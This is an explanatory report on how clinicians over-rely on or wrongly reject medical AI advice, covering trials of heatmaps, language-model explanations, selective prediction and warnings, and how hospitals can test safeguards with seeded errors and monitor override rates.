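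For some patients, the researchers used models they had built to be biased. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of them predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so the evidence that something was wrong was visible.

| AI the clinicians used | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
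|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped a little, but they did not eliminate the harm.

One reason may be that clinicians did not know what a suspicious heatmap meant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of them were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. To recognise a coloured patch over the collarbone as evidence of an error, a clinician has to know that the AI should have based its reading on the lungs and that it might not have.

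A language model's written explanation may not look different when the model is using the wrong information, as heatmaps did. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that such a model can write equally fluent reasons for a right answer and a wrong one. If that is true, fluency has a strength of 1 in Bayes' rule, and readers should ignore it. People don't ignore it, because a clear and confident explanation from a human expert is often a sign of knowledge.

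Their model of the mistake multiplies the odds that the AI is right by an extra factor:

perceived odds that the AI is right = correct odds × e^(λq)

Here q is how convincing the explanation seems, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to that. λ is zero for a reader who ignores how convincing the explanation seems. When λ is above zero, a convincing explanation makes the AI's answer seem more likely to be correct, whether or not it is.

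Khanna and colleagues asked 257 medical students in China to each choose drugs for 15 patients. For each patient, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice and then divided the points again. Some students saw only its recommendation, and others also saw its reasons. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time.

When the AI's advice was right, students who saw its explanations put 6.3 more points on the correct drug than students who didn't, but when it was wrong they put 4.9 fewer. They also became more confident in their answers in both cases. Stating probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, did not protect them. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points on the correct drug by 6.6 if the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 if it gave a single recommendation.

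The explanations still helped on average, with a net gain of 3.3 points. Given these two effects, they help overall as long as the AI is right more than about 44% of the time. But they help by moving people towards the AI's answer, whether or not it is right, so they are a poor safeguard when it is wrong.

The students had some evidence of their own about whether the AI was right. They changed their beliefs as if the AI with explanations were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures are too high, but they would be equal if the students couldn't tell the two cases apart. The researchers' model assumes that right and wrong explanations are equally fluent, and the results would look similar if wrong ones were slightly less convincing.

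A trial with less experienced students found greater harm. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 junior medical students to answer 25 exam questions with no explanation, with correct AI explanations, or with misleading ones that the researchers had deliberately made plausible. Solan's news report on the trial, *Study* (2026), gives the main figures.

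| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (scale of 1 to 3) | Share of errors that were the option the misleading explanation promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Counting all answers, students chose the promoted option on about 20% of questions without an explanation and about 64% with a misleading one. In the misleading group, students were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could not have used their confidence to detect an error.

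These students knew very little that could help them check an explanation. Without help they scored 21%, about what they would get by guessing among four or five options. The trial is therefore a good illustration of what happens when people have no evidence of their own, but a poor guide to how qualified doctors would do. Oddly, correct explanations barely helped, although students who followed misleading explanations so readily should have gained a lot from following correct ones. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) note in their editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the students had no supervision and worked in an artificial test setting. They suggest that people may learn less from a fluent ready-made answer than from working through a case.

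Doctors may be much harder to mislead than the public. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians who used a diagnostic AI with different kinds of explanation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice was convincingly explained, and people with more clinical experience were better at resisting bad advice.

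This is good evidence that a clinician's own knowledge can protect against persuasive wording. It is harder to reconcile with the CORA study, in which experienced doctors gave up more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The tasks may explain some of the difference. The AI's wording can't change what a doctor sees on a patient's skin, but a doctor answering an exam question from memory may reasonably doubt that memory when a guideline seems to contradict it.

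### The cost of checking

Even a doctor who could find the error may not have time to look for it. The cost depends on how long each check takes and how often it works:

time spent per error caught = time per check ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that the check exposes)

A warning that an AI is wrong 10% of the time could be worth acting on in one task and not in another, because the time needed to recheck an output and the chance of spotting an error both vary. In an invented example, a radiologist takes one minute to look again at each marked spot and catches 80% of the wrong marks, which works out to 12.5 minutes per error caught. A physician takes ten minutes to work through each written diagnosis again and catches 40% of the wrong ones, which works out to more than four hours per error caught.

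An accuracy disclosure affects only one part of this sum, the share of outputs the clinician believes are wrong. It doesn't make a check quicker or more likely to catch an error. A hospital could improve both, for instance by showing the relevant earlier scan next to the AI's output or by linking the alert to the drug reference.

Clinicians have little time in practice. In the Madrid trial, consultations lasted about six minutes and were 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the assistant, although the doctors had no real waiting room. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warned that time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias.

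Persuasive wording and the effort of checking can reinforce each other. A convincing explanation makes a check seem less necessary, and a doctor can glance at a citation instead of doing one. Seeing that the cited passage is about the right drug takes a few seconds, but judging whether it shows that this patient should have the drug takes more time and knowledge. A hurried doctor may confirm only that the drug matches and feel that they have checked the recommendation.

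Making checks easy is not enough, though, as the tissue task shows. People also need a prompt to check at the right moment, and several correct AI answers in a row don't provide one.

### Withholding the wrong outputs

If clinicians have difficulty spotting wrong AI outputs, one solution is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds an output when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians who see no output will make the same decisions they would have made without AI.

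In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. The patients again had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the researchers used the known diagnoses to replace every wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you". They also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of the total withheld, because no real system would perfectly identify the wrong ones.

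The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those few.

| Outcome | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding those predictions restored about five. The clinicians did not have to notice any errors to benefit. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant, so the true recovery may have been larger.

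The types of error are more informative than the total. Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment almost back to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed at 42%, significantly above the 31% without AI. The paper's title describes this as an increase in false negatives, which is accurate compared with no AI, but the rate hardly differed from that of clinicians who saw the wrong predictions.

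Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. Everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but people can forget what they have confirmed. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and withholds its prediction for pneumonia, a doctor may treat only the heart failure.

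The three cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have done worse with AI because they had tired or become less careful. That wouldn't affect the comparison between the two groups with AI, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may have taught the second group what a deferral means, but they also tended to be older and were more often physicians.

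A hospital can't copy this experiment exactly, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, which aren't available when a system is in use. A real system has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, usually from its own confidence scores, so it will show some confident errors and withhold some good advice. Clinicians would still have to catch the errors that get through, and they might be less suspicious than before if they assume the system has already removed the bad outputs. They would also need to learn not to read a missing prediction as a negative one. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training on this point could reduce the missed treatments, but nobody has tested it.

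## When caution makes clinicians reject correct advice

Studies of ear disease, early cancer of the gullet and chest X-rays give some idea of how much clinicians lose when they reject correct AI advice.

### Overruling an AI that was right 95% of the time

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three otology professors and ten residents to decide whether each of 100 images showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The clinicians first worked unaided, then saw the same images three months later with an AI's diagnosis. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, still below the 95% the AI achieved alone.

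In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians' final diagnoses were correct in 95.9% of the 395 assessments where they accepted the AI's diagnosis and in 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

The 64-point gap overstates how much rejecting advice reduced accuracy, because the clinicians chose which advice to reject. Random assignment would have made the two sets of cases similar, but clinicians may have rejected advice more often on difficult images, where both they and the AI were more likely to be wrong. Junior residents, who were the least accurate without AI, also made 48 of the 104 rejections and were right in only eight of those 48.

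A fairer comparison is between the clinicians' answers and the AI's answers in the same 104 assessments. The published counts imply that the AI got between 64 and 69 of these right. The clinicians got 33 right, so accepting the advice would have roughly doubled their correct diagnoses.

| AI's diagnosis, where it differed from the clinician's first one | Clinician accepted it | Clinician rejected it |
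|---|---|---|
| Correct | 379 | 64 to 69 |
| Wrong | 16 | 35 to 40 |

The clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They accepted about 85% of the correct diagnoses in the table and about 30% of the wrong ones. But the AI was right so often that they still rejected more correct diagnoses than wrong ones.

Some of these rejections may have had little to do with the AI. In another 33 assessments, clinicians first gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later when shown the AI's answer. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in how a person reads the same image twice. They also used only images on which two specialists had agreed, so the AI may have looked more accurate than it would in a clinic.

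A warning could have helped these clinicians only a little. They were right in about 92% of assessments when the AI was right, and in a little over half when it was wrong. By the break-even condition, even a warning that made them catch every AI error would have lowered their overall accuracy if it reduced their accuracy on correct advice by more than about two and a half percentage points.

### Mistakes that correct advice did not change

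Barrett's esophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,034 decisions that 22 endoscopists made with and without AI about videos of the condition. The AI was right 85% of the time, while the endoscopists were right 69% of the time without it and 74% with it.

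In 165 decisions (16%), the endoscopist was wrong despite correct advice from the AI. The endoscopist had also been wrong without AI in 154 of these, and had changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in the other 11. The study's abstract reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but that figure is the 11 decisions divided by all 122 changes of diagnosis. Endoscopists gave up 31 of their 710 initially correct diagnoses, or about 4%.

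The endoscopists changed their unaided diagnosis 36% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right, and 29% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong. They therefore rejected most advice that contradicted them, and rejected correct advice almost as often as wrong advice.

Roser and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the failure to use correct guidance. Aversion may explain part of this failure, but an endoscopist can trust an AI and still see nothing abnormal where it points. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that it "did not feel right".

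The AI's highlight had stayed on the screen for more than three seconds without a break in 82% of the cases where endoscopists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5% of the cases where they changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Endoscopists who learned to take steady highlights more seriously might accept more correct advice without accepting much more wrong advice, but the study did not test this.

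Clinicians may not follow an AI's advice even when they know the AI is accurate. Küper and colleagues told all their dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, yet when its advice was correct, the dermatologists corrected only 10% of their wrong first answers. Because the study had no comparison group that wasn't told the figure, its effect is unknown. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more corrected more of their mistakes but also gave up more of their right answers, as we would expect if trust mainly changes how readily clinicians accept advice.

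In the mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 46% of the radiologists' over-diagnoses came after they had opened a correct suggestion and chosen a higher category. About a quarter of their under-diagnoses came after they had opened a correct suggestion and chosen a lower one.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied how 227 radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. Both the AI and the radiologists estimated the probability of each condition, and the researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

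The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average.

Before starting, the radiologists read how developers had built the AI, how well it detected various conditions and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also learned that it used only the X-ray. They then looked at its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They still made two mistakes with its predictions, although the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without this information.

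The first mistake was giving the AI too little weight. Leaving out a constant, the model that best fitted their behaviour was:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^0.87 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how much more common the AI's prediction is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Both exponents would be 1 for someone who combined the evidence correctly.

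Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a condition, and the AI's prediction is nine times as common in patients who have it as in patients who don't. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 79%. With the weights in the formula, it rises only to 46%, so the radiologist still thinks the condition is probably absent.

The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI says 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, a radiologist using the formula would treat the AI's figure as further evidence of disease and raise their estimate to 67%.

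But the AI's prediction also takes the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives a higher figure for shadows like this one, a prediction of 30% is a reason to doubt that the patient has the condition. Suppose that among patients with such a shadow, a 30% prediction is twice as common in those without the condition as in those with it. The radiologist should then lower their estimate to 43%.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight misses some of its benefit but still does at least as well as without it. Treating the AI as independent can make people do worse than they would alone. In about a fifth of assessments, this mistake pushed radiologists in the wrong direction, and on average their estimates were less accurate with the AI than without it. A warning that lowers trust would make people give the AI even less weight and wouldn't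 help them avoid treating it as independent.

### How safeguards change the use of correct advice

Doctors tend to reject correct advice more often when they trust the AI less. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms with a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time, and to rate their trust in it after each case. When the AI was right but disagreed with them, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. When it was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. Trust was not randomly assigned, so doctors with low trust may have differed in other ways.

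Reviews report similar findings. Jackson and colleagues found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' prior attitude to AI influenced how readily they accepted its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected.

Few experiments on safeguards report separately how people responded to correct and wrong advice, and the clearest ones did not test clinicians. In two of Vicente and Matute's tissue-picture experiments, a generic warning or a stated error rate made people follow wrong advice less often and hardly affected their use of correct advice. Puppart and Aru's short AI literacy lesson mainly made pupils reject correct advice.

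The most favourable result for a warning comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), a 400-person experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Participants worked on law school logic questions, and some saw a disclaimer below each AI answer with a request to verify the information. Those who saw it followed correct advice more often and wrong advice less often than those who didn't, and a measure combining the two improved significantly.

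When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer made them move less towards the AI's estimates, but no better at choosing which ones to use. Its benefit on the logic questions could be due to chance, because each person answered only two questions of each type and the researchers tested three interventions on both tasks. The other two interventions, highlighting uncertain words and leaving the answer implicit, made people better at rejecting wrong advice on the logic questions. They also seemed to make people reject more correct advice, though that change was not significant.

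Srinivasan and Thomason tried to avoid this trade-off by having the AI give reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Across doctors and members of the public, the supporting reasons reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% when trust was low. The opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% when trust was high.

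Timing mattered, because doctors who saw supporting reasons with every case became less accurate. The method is hard to use on a ward because it relied on people rating their trust after every case, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

### When extra caution is worth its cost

Extra caution is easiest to justify when the AI is weak, either in general or on a particular type of output. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and radiologists working alone did better than the AI on those cases. A hospital could advise radiologists to rely more on their own reading when the AI's probability is in the middle of the range, while leaving them free to follow its confident predictions. The experiment did not test such advice.

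Whether caution is worthwhile also depends on who is using the AI. The dermatologists and medical students who already rejected most advice that contradicted them had little to gain from a warning. A group made up mostly of nurses had more room to improve, since they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations in the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*.

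The risk of a grave error can justify caution even with a good AI, but the cautious choice for the patient may be to follow the AI's advice. If the AI highlights a possible early cancer that an endoscopist can't see, a biopsy usually does far less harm than missing the cancer. If it highlights nothing, the cautious choice is to search again. For this task, a warning to double-check the AI's all-clears would therefore be better than a general warning to doubt the AI.

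The harm from giving an AI too little weight also depends on how likely disease must be before a clinician acts. The typical radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment behaved as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed abnormality, and so would recommend follow-up whenever the chance of disease was above one in three. The radiologist who reached 46% instead of 79% would still recommend it. One who started at 10% and saw the same AI prediction would reach 21% instead of 50%, and the patient would get no follow-up.

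Caution is more useful when clinicians can check the AI's advice quickly and reliably, as they could in the tissue task. The ear clinicians also worked fast, taking a median of three seconds per image, but junior residents who overruled the AI were right only one time in six. A second look would have taken them little time, but they would have had little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's.

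A check is more useful when it adds information the AI didn't have. Giving the radiologists each patient's clinical history made their estimates about 4% more accurate, while giving them the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average.

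## Testing a safeguard in one's own hospital

A hospital can't learn from published trials whether a warning, an accuracy figure or a course will work with its own staff and AI. It can find out by running a randomised test of how staff respond when the AI is wrong and when it is right.

### Choosing the error and the cases

The hospital should first write down which AI-related error it wants to prevent, using a description specific enough to count cases, such as "radiologists clear a scan because the software left a brain bleed unmarked" rather than "overreliance on AI". It should also decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the safeguard.

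The next step is to collect local cases, some that the AI got wrong and some that it got right, because cases from elsewhere may not show how the AI performs locally. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 NHS sites, the live data differed enough from the earlier test data that the AI's cut-off needed resetting.

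The hospital also has to know which outputs were wrong, because the labels used for scoring can affect the measured benefit of AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. Against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

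The AI was trained on labels from the same database, so a student who spotted disease that both the AI and the label had missed was marked wrong. The new grades weren't certain either, since the three graders often disagreed. A biopsy or later scan is a better standard. If neither is available, several specialists should judge each case separately, without seeing the AI's output. Leaving out the cases they disagree on makes scoring less ambiguous, but it removes difficult cases on which staff may rely most on the AI.

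### Randomising and scoring

The hospital then randomly chooses half of its readers to get the safeguard. Everyone reads the same cases with the same AI outputs, on the usual screen and at the usual point in their work. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that advice can seem useful in an experiment but may be unnecessary in practice if it appears after the clinician has entered an order.

The hospital can test an on-screen notice by randomising weeks instead of people, showing the notice in some weeks and hiding it in others. This doesn't work for training, because people can't unlearn a course, or for a displayed error rate, which they may remember after it disappears. To test those safeguards, the hospital needs to randomise people, and the untrained half can take the course once the test is over.

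The hospital scores the readers' final decisions separately for wrong and correct advice.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose staff accept 50% of wrong advice, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 35%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Each group needs about 167 wrong-advice decisions. If the AI is wrong in 5% of live cases, each group would have to read about 3,340 live cases to get that many.

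That assumes every decision is independent, but some readers accept more advice than others, so ten decisions by one reader are less informative than ten by different readers. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between readers. To allow for it, the hospital multiplies the number of decisions by:

1 + (wrong-advice decisions per reader − 1) × intraclass correlation

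With ten decisions per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9.

| Wrong-advice decisions per reader | Readers per group | Wrong-advice decisions per group | Live cases per group if the AI is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 | 3,340 |
| 10 | 32 | 317 | about 6,350 |
| 30 | 22 | 651 | about 13,000 |

Few hospitals have 64 radiologists to divide into two groups, so several hospitals may need to run the test together. Testing the same radiologists with and without the safeguard would take only about 15 of them, each making ten decisions with wrong advice in each condition, if differences between radiologists stayed the same. But this design works only for safeguards whose effect stops when the hospital removes them.

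With live cases, someone also has to find out which outputs were wrong, and a missed cancer may not come to light for years. If the hospital instead plants errors in a test set, it knows from the start which outputs are wrong. If ten of 40 test cases have wrong AI outputs, 32 readers can make the required decisions by reading a total of 1,280 cases instead of about 6,350.

A test set is much less useful for measuring whether extra caution makes readers reject more correct advice. In a yes/no task with an AI that is right 95% of the time, a loss of 0.8 points on correct advice would cancel a 15-point gain on wrong advice. With 30 correct outputs per reader, the same test would have a margin of error of about four points on correct advice, assuming that readers accept about 95% of it and the same correlation applies. Detecting a 0.8-point loss would take about 13,000 decisions on correct advice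 per group, even if the decisions were independent. Routine work supplies plenty of correct advice, so a hospital that adopts the safeguard should keep checking during that work whether staff reject more correct advice.

### What seeded errors can show

People may behave differently in a test. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers each reread 200 mammograms they had already reported in the clinic. Agreement between the test and clinic readings was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below the 0.77 for another group who took the same test twice. Readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic. But in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists did better in the clinic.

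Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) made the most realistic comparison in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session, they missed 12%. Evans and colleagues think the main reason is that people overlook rare things more often. Cancers made up half of the cases in the session but only about 1% in the clinic.

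A hospital therefore can't assume that staff accept wrong advice as often on the ward as in a test. The comparison between groups is more reliable because both work under the same artificial conditions. It could still understate a safeguard's benefit if being tested makes everyone more careful.

Airports have far more experience with this method. Their software adds stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and, when a screener reports a threat, shows whether it was real. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these inserted images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more of the inserted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But screeners caught a larger share of the inserted images than of the real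 items, so detection rates for the images were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would miss.

It took about 100 inserted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the formula that Buser and colleagues used, ten images would give a reliability of only about 0.19. A hospital that inserts ten errors per clinician can compare groups, but it shouldn't use the scores to judge individuals.

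Seeded errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an implausible scene. People may learn to spot fakes like these instead of threats. An invented AI mark could look just as odd if it had a score the software never gives, so it is better to replay errors the hospital's AI has made.

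### How seeding changes vigilance

Frequent errors make people more alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working without the system. Staff may therefore be more careful in a test seeded with errors than in daily work.

Seeding errors can also act as a safeguard. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a rare letter missed it less often when extra trials containing it were mixed in. The extra trials seem to have worked by making the letter feel more common, and they helped mainly with targets that looked like the ones inserted. Seeded false marks might therefore do little to make radiologists look for unmarked cancers. Both groups in a hospital's test need the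 same seeded errors, or the hospital can't separate the safeguard's effect from that of seeding.

The extra alertness may increase false alarms. Becker's students made almost no additional ones, but in a simulated screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted targets led people to find more targets and nearly tripled their false alarms.

### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

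A hospital should never put a deliberately wrong AI output in the record of a patient who is waiting for care. The safest option is a separate session that uses closed cases on a system with no link to live records. The organisers can tell staff that some outputs will be wrong without saying which, and go through the answers afterwards.

Inserting test cases into routine work is more realistic but needs more precautions. Evans and colleagues took images from past patients and gave them fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers. They blocked the cases from official reports, and radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal result learned that the case was a test. An ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part.

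A fictitious patient takes up time that a real one could have had. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* (Meng, Fei and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with actors who visit clinics unannounced. Clinicians could also mistake a real emergency for a test, so the hospital needs to give them a quick way to check. Finding out that a case is a test can create false reassurance too. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no inserted image.

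Consent doesn't remove every objection to misleading staff. *Simulation-based education* notes that clinicians may feel betrayed by an unannounced test even if they agreed to it months earlier. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* relies on an ethical analysis that accepts such deception when the results are confidential, the risk to participants is minimal and the research could be valuable. Its researchers destroyed the list linking clinics to their results. A hospital could similarly report only group results and keep individual scores from managers. Meng and colleagues add that participants should know beforehand how a data leak could affect their jobs.

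### Why override rates mislead

Many systems automatically log how often clinicians override their advice, but this rate alone doesn't show whether a safeguard works. If an AI gives 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, staff who override 50 outputs could have caught every error or none.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. In one study, clinicians overrode about 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of kidney-function alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney-function overrides.

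Reviewing overrides can't reveal overreliance, because the wrong advice that staff followed is among the outputs they accepted. Omission errors, where staff miss a problem that the system didn't flag, may not appear in the log because there was no alert to accept or reject. A hospital should therefore check a random sample of accepted, rejected and unflagged cases.

Logs can also record decisions wrongly. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later ordered the same prescription again. The researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override.

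### Repeating the test

The hospital should repeat the test after some months with new cases of similar difficulty. At the airport, screeners' scores rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. If possible, the comparison group should go without the safeguard until the repeat. A smaller gap between the groups would suggest that the safeguard's effect is fading, unless the comparison group has improved for other reasons.

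Between tests, warning signs include staff accepting outputs faster, catching fewer seeded errors or greatly underestimating the error rate. Each sign needs checking. Staff may, for example, work faster because they have become more skilled.

A hospital can monitor how often staff leave serious alerts unresolved. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tracked the share of visits that ended with the AI's most serious warning, a red flag, still showing. For the clinician at the 10th percentile, the rate fell from 20% to 0% during the study. Such a fall is an improvement only if the flags are right, so the researchers also compared clinical error rates in visits that ended with red, yellow and green flags.

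A course that teaches staff which cancers an AI misses can go out of date when the software is updated, even if staff remember it perfectly. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the same AI on 117,709 mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642, but 11 cancers lost the highest score. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the number with the highest score fell only from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers had lost that score and 23 had gained it.

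Updates can come quickly. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a system that its developer updated in months 9 and 15 of monitoring, adding new types of finding each time. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests rechecking many AI tools on recent local cases at least once a year. It also warns that a new version's benefits may not carry over to a particular hospital.

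When an update arrives, the hospital can run the old and new versions on its stored cases and list every output that changed. It can then correct the accuracy figures it discloses and replace any seeded errors that the AI no longer makes. If the new version makes a different kind of error, staff need a new test.

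## What the rules require hospitals and manufacturers to tell and teach

European Union law already requires hospitals to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and will later require manufacturers to disclose how accurate their medical AI is. The United States has rules on what manufacturers disclose, but will drop one of them on 28 December 2026. Neither the EU nor the United States requires anyone to show that a warning, an accuracy figure or a course helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

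### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them, which for medical AI are usually the manufacturer and the hospital. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. This category normally includes software that reads scans, but not a general chatbot that its developer doesn't intend for medical use, even if doctors consult it.

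In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the duty on AI literacy and postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Its recitals, which explain the amendments, do not mention any changes to the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 26.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies to AI medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Manufacturers and hospitals | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
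| 13 | Manufacturers | Give hospitals instructions that state the AI's expected accuracy and known limitations | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Manufacturers | Supply the AI in a form that lets people oversee it, stay aware of automation bias and override it | 2 August 2028 |
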